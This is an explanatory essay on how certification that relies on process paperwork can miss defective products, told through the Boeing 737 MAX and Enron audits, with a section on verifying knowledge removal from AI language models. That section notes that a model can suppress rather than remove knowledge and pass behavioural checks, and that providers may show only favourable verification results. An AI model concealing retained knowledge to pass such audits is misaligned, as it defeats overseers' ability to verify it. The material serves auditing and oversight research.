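# Certification failures where trusted paperwork hid a defective product, and what they imply for certifying knowledge removal from AI models

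## What does certifying a process establish about the product?

Certification assures others that a product, a service or a set of accounts meets stated requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as written assurance, called a certificate, from an independent body. The certifier may be a regulator that approves an aircraft type, an audit firm that signs a company's accounts, or a private body that inspects a factory for a fee. Many private certifiers are also accredited, meaning that another body has formally recognised that they work to international standards.

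Certificates matter most to people who cannot check a product themselves. A passenger cannot examine flight software, a shareholder cannot call the company's bank, and a patient cannot judge a tablet by looking at it. Certifiers can often examine only a little more of the finished product, so they judge it largely by the maker's process, meaning its written procedures, records and internal checks. Whether that is good enough depends on the assumptions needed to infer the product's quality from the process.

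### Process evidence and outcome evidence

A certifier can check whether a tablet contains the right dose by dissolving it and measuring the active ingredient. This is outcome evidence, meaning evidence from examining the finished product. But the test destroys the tablet, so nobody tests a whole batch. *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, a guide from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets out of 2 million. For the other 1,999,900, the regulator relies heavily on process evidence, which is evidence about how the manufacturer made the product: procedures, logs, internal controls, sign-offs and the manufacturer's own test records. The regulator uses this evidence to judge whether staff were trained, whether they calibrated the machines, and whether the laboratory is reliable.

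The maker's test records count as process evidence, even though someone examined a tablet to produce them, because a certifier who reads them examines only the records. Unless the certifier repeats or watches the measurement, the recorded figure is only as reliable as the maker's honesty and competence.

Whether a manufacturer followed the rules does not determine whether its product meets specifications. Under US law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the company broke the manufacturing rules, but the FDA points out that such a drug may still meet its specifications. The worrying case is the reverse, in which a plant follows every rule and ships tablets with the wrong dose.

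Outside medicine, the best-known process certificates cover an organisation's quality management system, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and checks through which it controls its work. The leading standard for these systems is ISO 9001, which more than a million organisations use, according to ISO. Its latest edition appeared in September 2026. A company with an ISO 9001 certificate has satisfied a certifier that its system meets the standard. The certificate does not cover the company's products, so ISO (2003), in guidance on advertising the certificate, told companies to keep the certification mark off products and packaging.

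Yet customers buy from certified companies because they infer something about the product. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), encouraged this inference. It said customers could expect that a certified organisation "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". The statement, which IAF's *expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019) has since superseded, also cautioned that certification does not necessarily ensure full conformity. Both claims can be true, but they leave the customer with an unstated probability that the product conforms.

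Regulators sometimes use delegated certification, in which the maker's employees do part of the regulator's work. The person who checks a design for the regulator may then be paid by the company that wants it approved.

Auditors face much the same choice as drug inspectors. They can check a balance or transaction directly, such as by asking a bank to confirm a deposit, which is called a substantive test. They can also test fewer transactions if the company's internal controls appear to work, which is called control reliance. *AS 2301*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), allows auditors to rely on controls after testing them and to adjust their substantive procedures to match.

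### Why certifiers rely on the process at all

The plainest reason to check the process is that it costs less than relying on direct tests alone. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's controls and its accounts together, refers to reducing the work that an opinion on the accounts would otherwise need. Scale is another reason, since an audit team cannot trace every transaction of a large company and a laboratory cannot dissolve 2 million tablets. Direct tests can also give less assurance in some cases, even when there is money for them. Under PCAOB's *AU Section 319*, an older standard, an auditor gets much less assurance from substantive tests (direct tests of the accounts) alone when the company's records exist only in electronic form. With no paper original to compare an entry with, the entry's reliability depends heavily on the system that produced it.

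The more serious argument is that some properties lie beyond any test that anyone could run. Aviation supplies the classic case. For critical equipment on civil airliners, the figure that engineers quote most often is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is less extravagant than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that it leaves a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer at least one such failure over 30 years, and that is for one system among many on board. (The official requirement excluded software faults. They thought it should include them.)

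Demonstrating a failure rate of one per billion hours by flying a single aircraft day and night would take about 114,155 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight, and calculated the expected wait for a single failure. It is 1,141,550 years with one specimen on test, 114,155 years with ten, and 114 years with ten thousand. A single failure is also a very poor basis for estimating a rate.

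Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the opposite case, in which the tester never sees a failure. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its reliability. On their Bayesian model, the probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. So even after 114,155 faultless years, the observer has only an even chance of seeing another 114,155. After a more realistic 1,000 hours of faultless testing, the formula gives about a one in a million chance of a billion more faultless hours.

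Repairing faults as they appear does not make the method workable, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones cause failures less and less often. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on one experimental program and estimated that its programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

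These results do not hold for every product. Butler and Finelli concede that a system that receives one input a day, but can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and that the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the means of judging its output can be trusted. Whether testing can establish a property therefore depends on the product and the budget, and a certifier who claims that it can't should show the calculation.

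The fact that tests cannot establish a property is no reason to think that procedures can. Defenders of process certification overlook this when they conclude that the certifier must go by the process where the calculation comes out badly. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has produced n ultra-reliable systems in n attempts, and one starts with no view of its merits, the expected probability of success on the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would take 998 consecutive successes, each with a service record long enough to prove it. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that arguments from the development method alone support "only modest claims". Adding a long faultless test to a good process raises confidence, but not dramatically.

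They were therefore unimpressed by how regulators certified flight software. In their paraphrase, the official position was that a very low failure probability is necessary, that nobody can demonstrate it, and that some other, insufficient method will have to do. They later reported that some colleagues called this a caricature, but in 2011 they still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the odds of achieving such a low failure probability.

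Another option is to require less of the product. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate, redundant safety mechanisms. The argument that only process evidence can certify certain properties is therefore right in a limited sense. If the certifier must decide before the product enters service, and no redesign will relax the requirement, process evidence may be most of the evidence available, but the reliability it supports can still fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

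### Four assumptions behind the paperwork

For process evidence to vouch for a product, four things have to be true:

1. The procedure is adequate, in the sense that a maker who follows it gets a sound product.
2. The maker followed it.
3. The records are true.
4. The records describe the product that the maker delivered.

Each of these can be false while the file looks perfect. In the tablet example, if the written mixing time is too short to spread the ingredient evenly, every batch record will still show that the tablets were mixed for the prescribed time. Whether that time is long enough is a question of chemistry, which compliance records can't answer.

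A completed form shows whether staff followed the procedure only in as much detail as its boxes allow. An operator who ticks "machine cleaned" after a quick rinse may sincerely believe the tick is truthful, and skipping a step that has no box leaves no record.

False records are even harder to spot, because the person who writes them knows what an inspector expects, so they can easily be tidier than honest ones. A technician may invent a figure, or retest a failing sample until it passes and file only the passing result.

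Finally, accurate records of a sound procedure may be irrelevant because they describe a different product from the one being sold. The factory may have switched to a cheaper ingredient after approval, or the certifier's samples may have come from a different production line than the tablets on sale.

Strength on one point does not make up for weakness on another, so even perfect records of a bad procedure are worth very little. The four points are also not independent, because a maker who secretly ships something cheaper will usually have to falsify a record to hide it.

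An inadequate procedure tends to produce an honest failure, in which everyone follows the rules and the records are true, but the product is defective because the rules missed something. False records produce a fraudulent failure. Surprise inspections, forensic checks on data and penalties for lying can't fix an inadequate procedure that people follow sincerely, and improving the procedure doesn't stop people from falsifying records. A test of the finished product can expose both kinds of failure, provided that it measures the property that has gone wrong and that the certifier, rather than the maker, picks the sample. The two kinds are not always easy to separate, since people who suspect that a procedure is inadequate may keep quiet about it. A single case can also involve both. The Boeing 737 MAX went through the approved process, but in a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice,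 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about the aircraft's flight-control software.

### Removing knowledge from an AI model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from a vast amount of text. It stores what it learns across billions of numerical parameters, so an inspector cannot confirm that a fact is missing by looking it up. Developers may still want, or be required, to ensure that a model lacks certain knowledge. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right to have their data erased, and a model can retain the influence of that data after the developer has deleted the files. A developer may also want a model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

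Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave a model without specified data or knowledge. Data filtering takes the material out of the training data before training, while unlearning changes a model that has already been trained. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning must produce a model indistinguishable from one that the same algorithm would have produced from the remaining data alone. This typically requires retraining, although a developer can save work by splitting the data into shards, training a sub-model on each, and retraining only the sub-model whose shard held the unwanted material. Approximate unlearning aims for a model that is close to the retrained one in its parameters or behaviour, and it takes much less computation.

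The exact definition concerns how a model could have been produced. A tester who has only the finished model has nothing to compare it with, so they must rely on the developer's account of the training or pay for a retrained model. This is another form of the aviation problem. Behavioural tests are also limited, because no list of questions can cover every way someone might draw out a piece of knowledge.

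A model may also stop showing knowledge that it still holds in recoverable form. This is called suppression, and it can look just like removal from the outside because the model fails to answer in both cases. A relearning test is meant to distinguish the two. The tester briefly trains a copy of the model, for instance on a small amount of related material, and measures how fast the knowledge returns. If it returns much faster than a model that never had the knowledge could learn it, the knowledge was probably still there. Researchers have found this with some published unlearning methods.

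Outsiders can rarely run such a test without the developer's cooperation. Xue and colleagues note that most machine-learning services run as opaque systems on the provider's own servers. A model can also pass one verification criterion and fail another, and they warn that a provider may present only the results that suggest compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest could they rule out material deception. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judge that current practice reaches the lowest level at best and that the top two are not yet feasible.

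## How was the Boeing 737 MAX certified with a dangerous flight-control system?

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved in March 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

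The FAA knew that MCAS existed when it approved the aircraft, but its certification engineers didn't review the software in detail until after the first crash. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that some of them only then fully understood how it worked. Until that review, Boeing's own employees had done most of the checking.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA must approve every American aircraft design, but the law lets it delegate part of the checking. It has delegated work to companies since 1956. The current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005, and every delegated organisation had to join it by November 2009, according to an audit by the inspector general of the FAA's parent department, the Department of Transportation (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2015).

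Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company to appoint employees who decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether designs comply with its rules. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives. They had a duty to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. The fullest account of their position is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

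Before ODA, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. ODA put Boeing managers and advisers between the engineers and the FAA, partly to spare FAA specialists a stream of questions. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that people under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought that check was gone. Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not think pressure was a significant problem.

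An FAA office of 45 people, 24 of them engineers, oversaw all of Boeing's programmes (the inspector general counted 42 people, 23 of them engineers). There was roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work. The inspector general had already found in 2015 that the problems FAA overseers caught under ODA were often minor, such as paperwork errors.

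The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk items to Boeing and to stay directly involved in safety-critical or novel ones. It also kept the final decision on the type certificate, which approves the design as a whole. But Boeing's share of the certification tasks grew from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91, or 87 percent, by November 2016, four months before approval. The House committee took these figures from a timeline of the certification by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020).

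Boeing's 87 percent share was not unusual. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The kind of work delegated to Boeing mattered more than the amount. The FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS, then late in the process delegated final approval of the system to Boeing. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* also reported that the delegated work included the flight-control plans that covered MCAS.

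The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, published a second detailed review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It noted that the FAA had let Boeing's unit accept many of the certification plans, which set out how a company will show that its design meets the rules. JATR did not think this was widespread practice. It meant that Boeing employees approved some of the methods for showing compliance as well as the results.

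### What MCAS did

By 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a rival from scratch. Instead it put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The existing engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so there was no room for larger ones, and Boeing mounted the new engines further forward. AVweb's *Review Panel* explains that this made the nose tend to rise slightly at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to make the controls feel as they did on earlier 737s.

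A vane on each side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that vane's reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. A false high reading would therefore make MCAS push the nose down in ordinary flight, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

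Boeing designed the first version of the system for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where a control surface must move further to have the same effect. Each activation could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. In the covering letter to the JATR submission, the team's chair described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

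The manufacturer rates how bad a failure of such a system would be, and that hazard rating determines how much protection the system needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one vane.

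The lower rating was defensible only if pilots reacted quickly. Federal guidance assumed they would respond within about four seconds. But in 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a company simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing engineers recorded the finding in an internal document on MCAS requirements, explaining that after such a delay the crew could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. According to the House committee, several authorised representatives knew of this result between 2015 and 2018, but none of them told the FAA because no specific rule required it.

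The rating depended on almost every airline crew reacting in time, and a professional test pilot had not. One slow reaction in a simulator does not show how often crews would react slowly, so the obvious next step was to give a range of ordinary crews a false reading in the simulator. A few days of such tests would have shown whether a ten-second reaction was exceptional, whereas testing could not settle the failure rates in section 1.

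### How the changes passed review

Boeing wanted to play down MCAS in its documents from 2013. Minutes of a meeting that June recorded a fear that calling it a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan to describe it externally as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing feature of the 737. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had only agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use only.

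The rules also encouraged people to think of MCAS as a small addition. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, and Boeing applied for an amended type certificate rather than a new one. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the applicant then has to show compliance only for the parts that change and the areas those changes affect. Some requirements that applied to the MAX dated from 1967. JATR found that this procedure worked for discrete changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects, how systems work together, or how pilots behave.

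Several engineers raised the right questions. In 2015 Boeing engineers, including a representative, expressed concern that MCAS relied on one vane. In June 2016 a test pilot had trouble with the controls when MCAS activated repeatedly during a flight, and a representative asked whether pilots could cope. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Colleagues largely dismissed another question about false readings from the vane. The House committee found no sign that these concerns reached the FAA.

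Between those exchanges, on 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved the stronger version of MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The chief project engineer later told the committee that when he approved the design, he was unfamiliar with its reliance on a single vane and its ability to activate repeatedly.

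Boeing never submitted certification documents on the MCAS changes, including the system's much greater power to lower the nose, as AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reported from the inspector general's timeline. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to Courthouse News.

At each step, people considered too narrow a question about MCAS. In 2013, Boeing's team considered what to call the software. The reviewers of the June 2016 flight considered whether it broke a requirement, and FAA staff considered whether the manual needed to mention it. No rule required a full reassessment after the redesign, so nobody had to check whether a crew could handle the redesigned MCAS if its one vane failed.

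### From a bad sensor to two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left vane on a Lion Air MAX with a refurbished one. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the replacement gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain logged the warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn that cutting the power had worked.

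That crew took off as Lion Air flight 610 the next morning. The vane's readings were still wrong, and MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times amid confusing alarms. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The vane also had paperwork problems. It came from a Florida repair firm whose certificate the FAA later revoked, partly because the firm had failed for more than nine years to complete and keep records as its manual required. The Lion Air mechanic gave investigators photographs that supposedly documented his work on the vane, but the investigators found that they showed a different aircraft.

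On 7 November the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, telling crews how to respond if the stabiliser moved on its own. Boeing worked on new software with a target date of 12 April 2019. On 10 March 2019, shortly after a normal take-off from Addis Ababa, the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to give false readings. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days later.

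The Denpasar flight showed that a crew could survive the failure, which gives limited support to commentators who blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots. But that crew needed help from a third person, whereas Boeing's hazard rating had assumed that two ordinary pilots would manage by themselves. The captains of the two flights that crashed had each flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. The first three safety issues listed in FAA (2022), the agency's review of the aircraft's return to service, were the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

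### Three readings of the same certification

Investigators agree on most of these facts but draw different conclusions from them. In a 2021 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had "followed the established certification process". The auditors attributed the "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS to gaps in communication and to weaknesses in the FAA's guidance, which dealt poorly with new technology in old models. The senior Republicans on the House committee had taken a similar view of the earlier timeline, saying in a statement published by AJOT that the FAA had followed its process but that the assumptions behind its decisions now needed review.

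Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The House committee's Democratic majority judged the same compliance much more harshly, calling two crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months clear evidence that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The crashes do show that compliance was not enough to make an aircraft safe, but they don't show that the system was bad at its job in general. JATR's chair noted that the same system had helped to produce airliners that suffered only one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. But he also warned that as aircraft systems grow more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, regulations become less likely to cover every scenario, and a good record with simpler aircraft offers little reassurance about more complex ones. The committee also said the good record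 had bred complacency.

JATR faulted how the FAA had used delegation. In a passage that AVweb quotes, the team held that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is adequately engaged. On the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The 94 percent figure for other aircraft lends some support to JATR's view of delegation, since heavy delegation was normal and did not normally lead to crashes like these.

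JATR's reading is hard to apply because nobody can say in advance how much engagement is "adequate", and after a crash it is easy to say there was too little. JATR counted two technical staff per Boeing programme, which was unlikely to be enough for a heavily delegated project. Delegation may be safe in principle, but the FAA delegated partly because it was short of staff, and the same shortage left it less able to supervise the delegated work.

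These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the inspector general mainly described whether people had followed the process, while the House majority judged the process itself. They still disagree about how much blame Boeing deserves for the information it did not pass on.

### Inadequate rules or withheld information?

The first of the four assumptions in section 1, that the procedure is adequate, failed most plainly. A company could honestly follow the Changed Product Rule and never examine how a new function worked with the rest of the aircraft and its crew. The guidance on pilots' reaction times was out of date, according to JATR. The representatives, who were meant to observe on the FAA's behalf, had no specific duty to report a test result that undermined a hazard rating.

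The second assumption, that the maker followed the procedure, mostly held, although JATR found that some available human-factors rules and methods had been applied only partly or not at all. Boeing also broke a requirement in its own design document that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive. MCAS interfered with recovery in both crashes.

Boeing's silence matters more for the other two assumptions, which concern the records. After March 2016, the FAA's documents on MCAS could be accurate about the early version and still be wrong about the aircraft that Boeing was going to deliver. A different system provides a clearer example of the same failure. The certified design included an alert that warned pilots when the two vanes disagreed, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing and at least one authorised representative knew this in 2017, but the company went on delivering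 aircraft without telling the airlines or the FAA. The alert was not safety-critical, but the aircraft on which it did not work did not match the certified design.

Describing MCAS as part of an older system was misleading at best. As Section 1 mentioned, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's admission still stands, but it would be a mistake to blame the whole affair on one man's lie.

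Full disclosure by Boeing might have exposed the problem even under the old rules. The House committee, drawing on JATR, thought that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. That is plausible, but their managers would also have had to listen. In February 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the company's decision to remove copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning, because its experts feared that fuel could ignite. Boeing appealed, and FAA management overturned the rejection a week later.

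Certification can also fail without any known concealment, as it did with the Boeing 787. After a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had failed to consider the most severe effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had missed this when it reviewed the assessment.

If Boeing had been no more candid but the rules had required disclosure of any test that contradicted a hazard rating, silence about the ten-second result would have been a breach. Some people would still have kept quiet, but the representatives who raised concerns internally do not seem to have been intent on deceiving the regulator. They seem to have taken a narrow view of their duties, which the rules allowed. The inadequate procedure therefore looks like the deeper cause, because it let an unsafe design through and permitted most of the withholding.

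### The reforms and Boeing's authority since

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. A Senate Commerce Committee report credits several investigations and the whistleblowers who informed them. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature of an airliner, it must now review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind those findings. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA, rather than the company alone, approves the people who act on the FAA's behalf, and it can impose larger fines on a manufacturer that puts undue pressure on them. According to Fierce Sensors, Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two earlier cases involving such pressure.

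By then the FAA had approved the redesigned MAX, on 18 November 2020. It made the redesign's compliance findings itself instead of delegating them, according to HSToday's report on a later inspector general's review. But direct testing had weaknesses too. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. Those tests were meant to replace the assumption that had proved wrong. The inspector general also reported that the FAA still lacked data on pilots' reactions.

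The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the 2021 audit. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quoted the auditors' verdict that "much work remains". In June 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, the DOT Office of Inspector General still listed two recommendations as open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule to cover the integration of new technology, the gap through which MCAS was certified. This is the main correction to the procedure that most clearly failed. The other is to establish proper records and written procedures in the FAA group that evaluates aircraft for pilot training, including formal documentation of what it approves.

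The 2020 law also required an expert panel to examine ODA. In February 2024 the panel delivered its report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, which made 53 recommendations, 44 to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA agreed with all 53, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

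By then attention had shifted from design to manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a MAX in flight. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 recommendations on how the FAA oversees Boeing's production. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reported that the auditors found the FAA had not adequately ensured that Boeing and its suppliers could make parts that matched the approved design. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when to return delegated authority to Boeing.

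That last finding concerns the authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. MCAS was approved through type certification, which covers the design itself. After the crashes, the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing them for some aircraft of both types in alternate weeks. Boeing kept its ODA throughout, so its employees still do certification work on the company's own designs on the FAA's behalf, within the limits of the 2020 law.

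## Why did auditors approve the accounts of Enron and Wirecard?

Unlike the officials who approved the 737 MAX, auditors can ask a company's banks and customers whether its figures are true. Yet Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, until the year before it collapsed in 2001, and EY approved those of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. In 2020, €1.9 billion of Wirecard's cash turned out to be missing and had probably never existed.

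Control reliance, which means testing less because the company's controls seem sound, is a possible cause in both cases, but it explains less than one might expect. Andersen knew a good deal about Enron's deals firsthand, and EY did ask outsiders to confirm Wirecard's money.

### A partnership called Chewco

Enron's bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time. Shortly before it, the board asked a committee to investigate the partnerships that kept debts and losses out of Enron's accounts. William Powers, a law school dean who had just become a director, led the committee. *Report of the Special Investigation Committee* (Powers, 2002) describes several of these partnerships, the simplest of which is Chewco.

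Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, each owned half of an investment partnership called JEDI. Because Enron did not control JEDI, it could leave JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. In 1997 CalPERS agreed to sell its half for $383 million, and Enron needed another independent partner. Under the accounting practice of the time, a special-purpose partnership such as Chewco counted as independent only if outsiders controlled it and had put in at least 3 percent of its capital at their own risk.

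Chewco bought the CalPERS stake with a $240 million bank loan that Enron guaranteed, a $132 million advance from JEDI itself and about $11.5 million of supposed outside equity. The equity was almost exactly 3 percent of the total. But the bank had lent most of the equity too, and JEDI's money funded $6.6 million of cash collateral for that lending. Subtracting the collateral leaves at most $4.9 million of equity at risk, or about 1.3 percent of the total.

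Chewco's manager, Michael Kopper, was also an Enron insider. His boss, Andrew Fastow, who later became Enron's chief financial officer, had wanted to run Chewco himself. The Los Angeles Times (2002), citing the Powers inquiry, reported that Fastow put Kopper in charge after Enron's lawyers told him that the company would have to disclose Fastow's own role. Kopper collected about $2 million in fees for managing a partnership that seemed to need little management.

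In November 2001 Enron admitted that Chewco and JEDI should always have been included in its accounts. The correction cut its 1998 profit of $703 million by $133 million and added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997.

Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, told Congress that his auditors had examined Chewco in 1997. The information they received showed about $11.4 million from an unrelated bank, enough to pass the 3 percent test. He said they learned of the collateral agreement only in 2001. If so, Andersen examined the right item, but its client had given it incomplete papers.

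### The controls on Fastow's deals

Chewco was small compared with LJM1 and LJM2, two investment partnerships that Fastow formed in 1999 and managed while he was Enron's chief financial officer. They bought assets from Enron and helped it report hedges against falls in the value of its investments. Fastow therefore stood to gain personally if Enron got a bad price.

The board knew about this conflict and let Fastow go ahead, on the understanding that others would watch him. Enron's chief accounting officer and chief risk officer were to approve every deal with the partnerships, and two board committees were to review the deals once a year. The board later added a review of his earnings from LJM2 and required approval from Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president.

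Powers found that the controls were too weak and badly carried out. Skilling's signature was missing from many approval forms. The chief risk officer took a narrower view of his job than the directors thought, and the committees' annual reviews were brief. In at least 13 deals with LJM2, Enron's negotiators reported directly or indirectly to Fastow, according to Salon (2002). The directors did not learn how much he was making until October 2001. Powers put the figure at $30 million, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002).

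The controls were mainly meant to ensure that Enron got a fair price, so even diligent managers might have missed the larger problem, which was that many of the biggest deals had no real business purpose. CNN Money quoted Powers's finding that they were designed to produce favourable accounts, "not to achieve bona fide economic objectives or to transfer risk". For example, a group of entities called the Raptors supposedly insured Enron against losses on its investments, but their ability to pay depended largely on Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Through the Raptors, it kept almost $1 billion of losses out of its results over about a year.

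Enron mentioned the partnerships in its public filings, but Powers called these disclosures "obtuse" (Los Angeles Times, *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*) and thought they failed to convey what was going on.

Powers could not compel anyone to testify, and his committee consisted of Enron directors judging their own board. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could compel testimony. It issued over 50 subpoenas, and its staff went through more than 350 boxes of documents. The subcommittee was harsher on the directors, concluding that they had knowingly let Enron engage in high-risk accounting and had ignored many warnings.

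### What Andersen knew

The directors relied on controls that hardly worked, but Andersen had other sources of information. Its accountants advised Enron on the partnerships as it set them up. According to Powers, the firm billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, on top of its normal audit fees.

Andersen was also uneasy about the results. In February 1999 David Duncan, its lead partner on the Enron account, wrote in notes for a meeting with the board's audit committee that many of Enron's accounting practices "push limits" and that others might well take a different view of them. On 5 February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about Fastow's conflict of interest and Enron's heavy use of aggressive accounting, and decided to stay. A week later Andersen told the audit committee that it had found no material weakness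 in Enron's internal controls.

The auditors already had much of the information about the deals that should have corrected any excessive faith in the controls. The problem was more often what they were willing to accept. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to the treatment of some Enron transactions, but the audit team did not always follow his advice. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

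Andersen had obvious reasons to accommodate Enron. Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, and partners at the February meeting thought the total could reach $100 million a year. In the 1990s Enron had also handed Andersen much of its internal audit, which checks a company's controls on behalf of its management and board. Andersen's external auditors might therefore have to assess their own colleagues' work.

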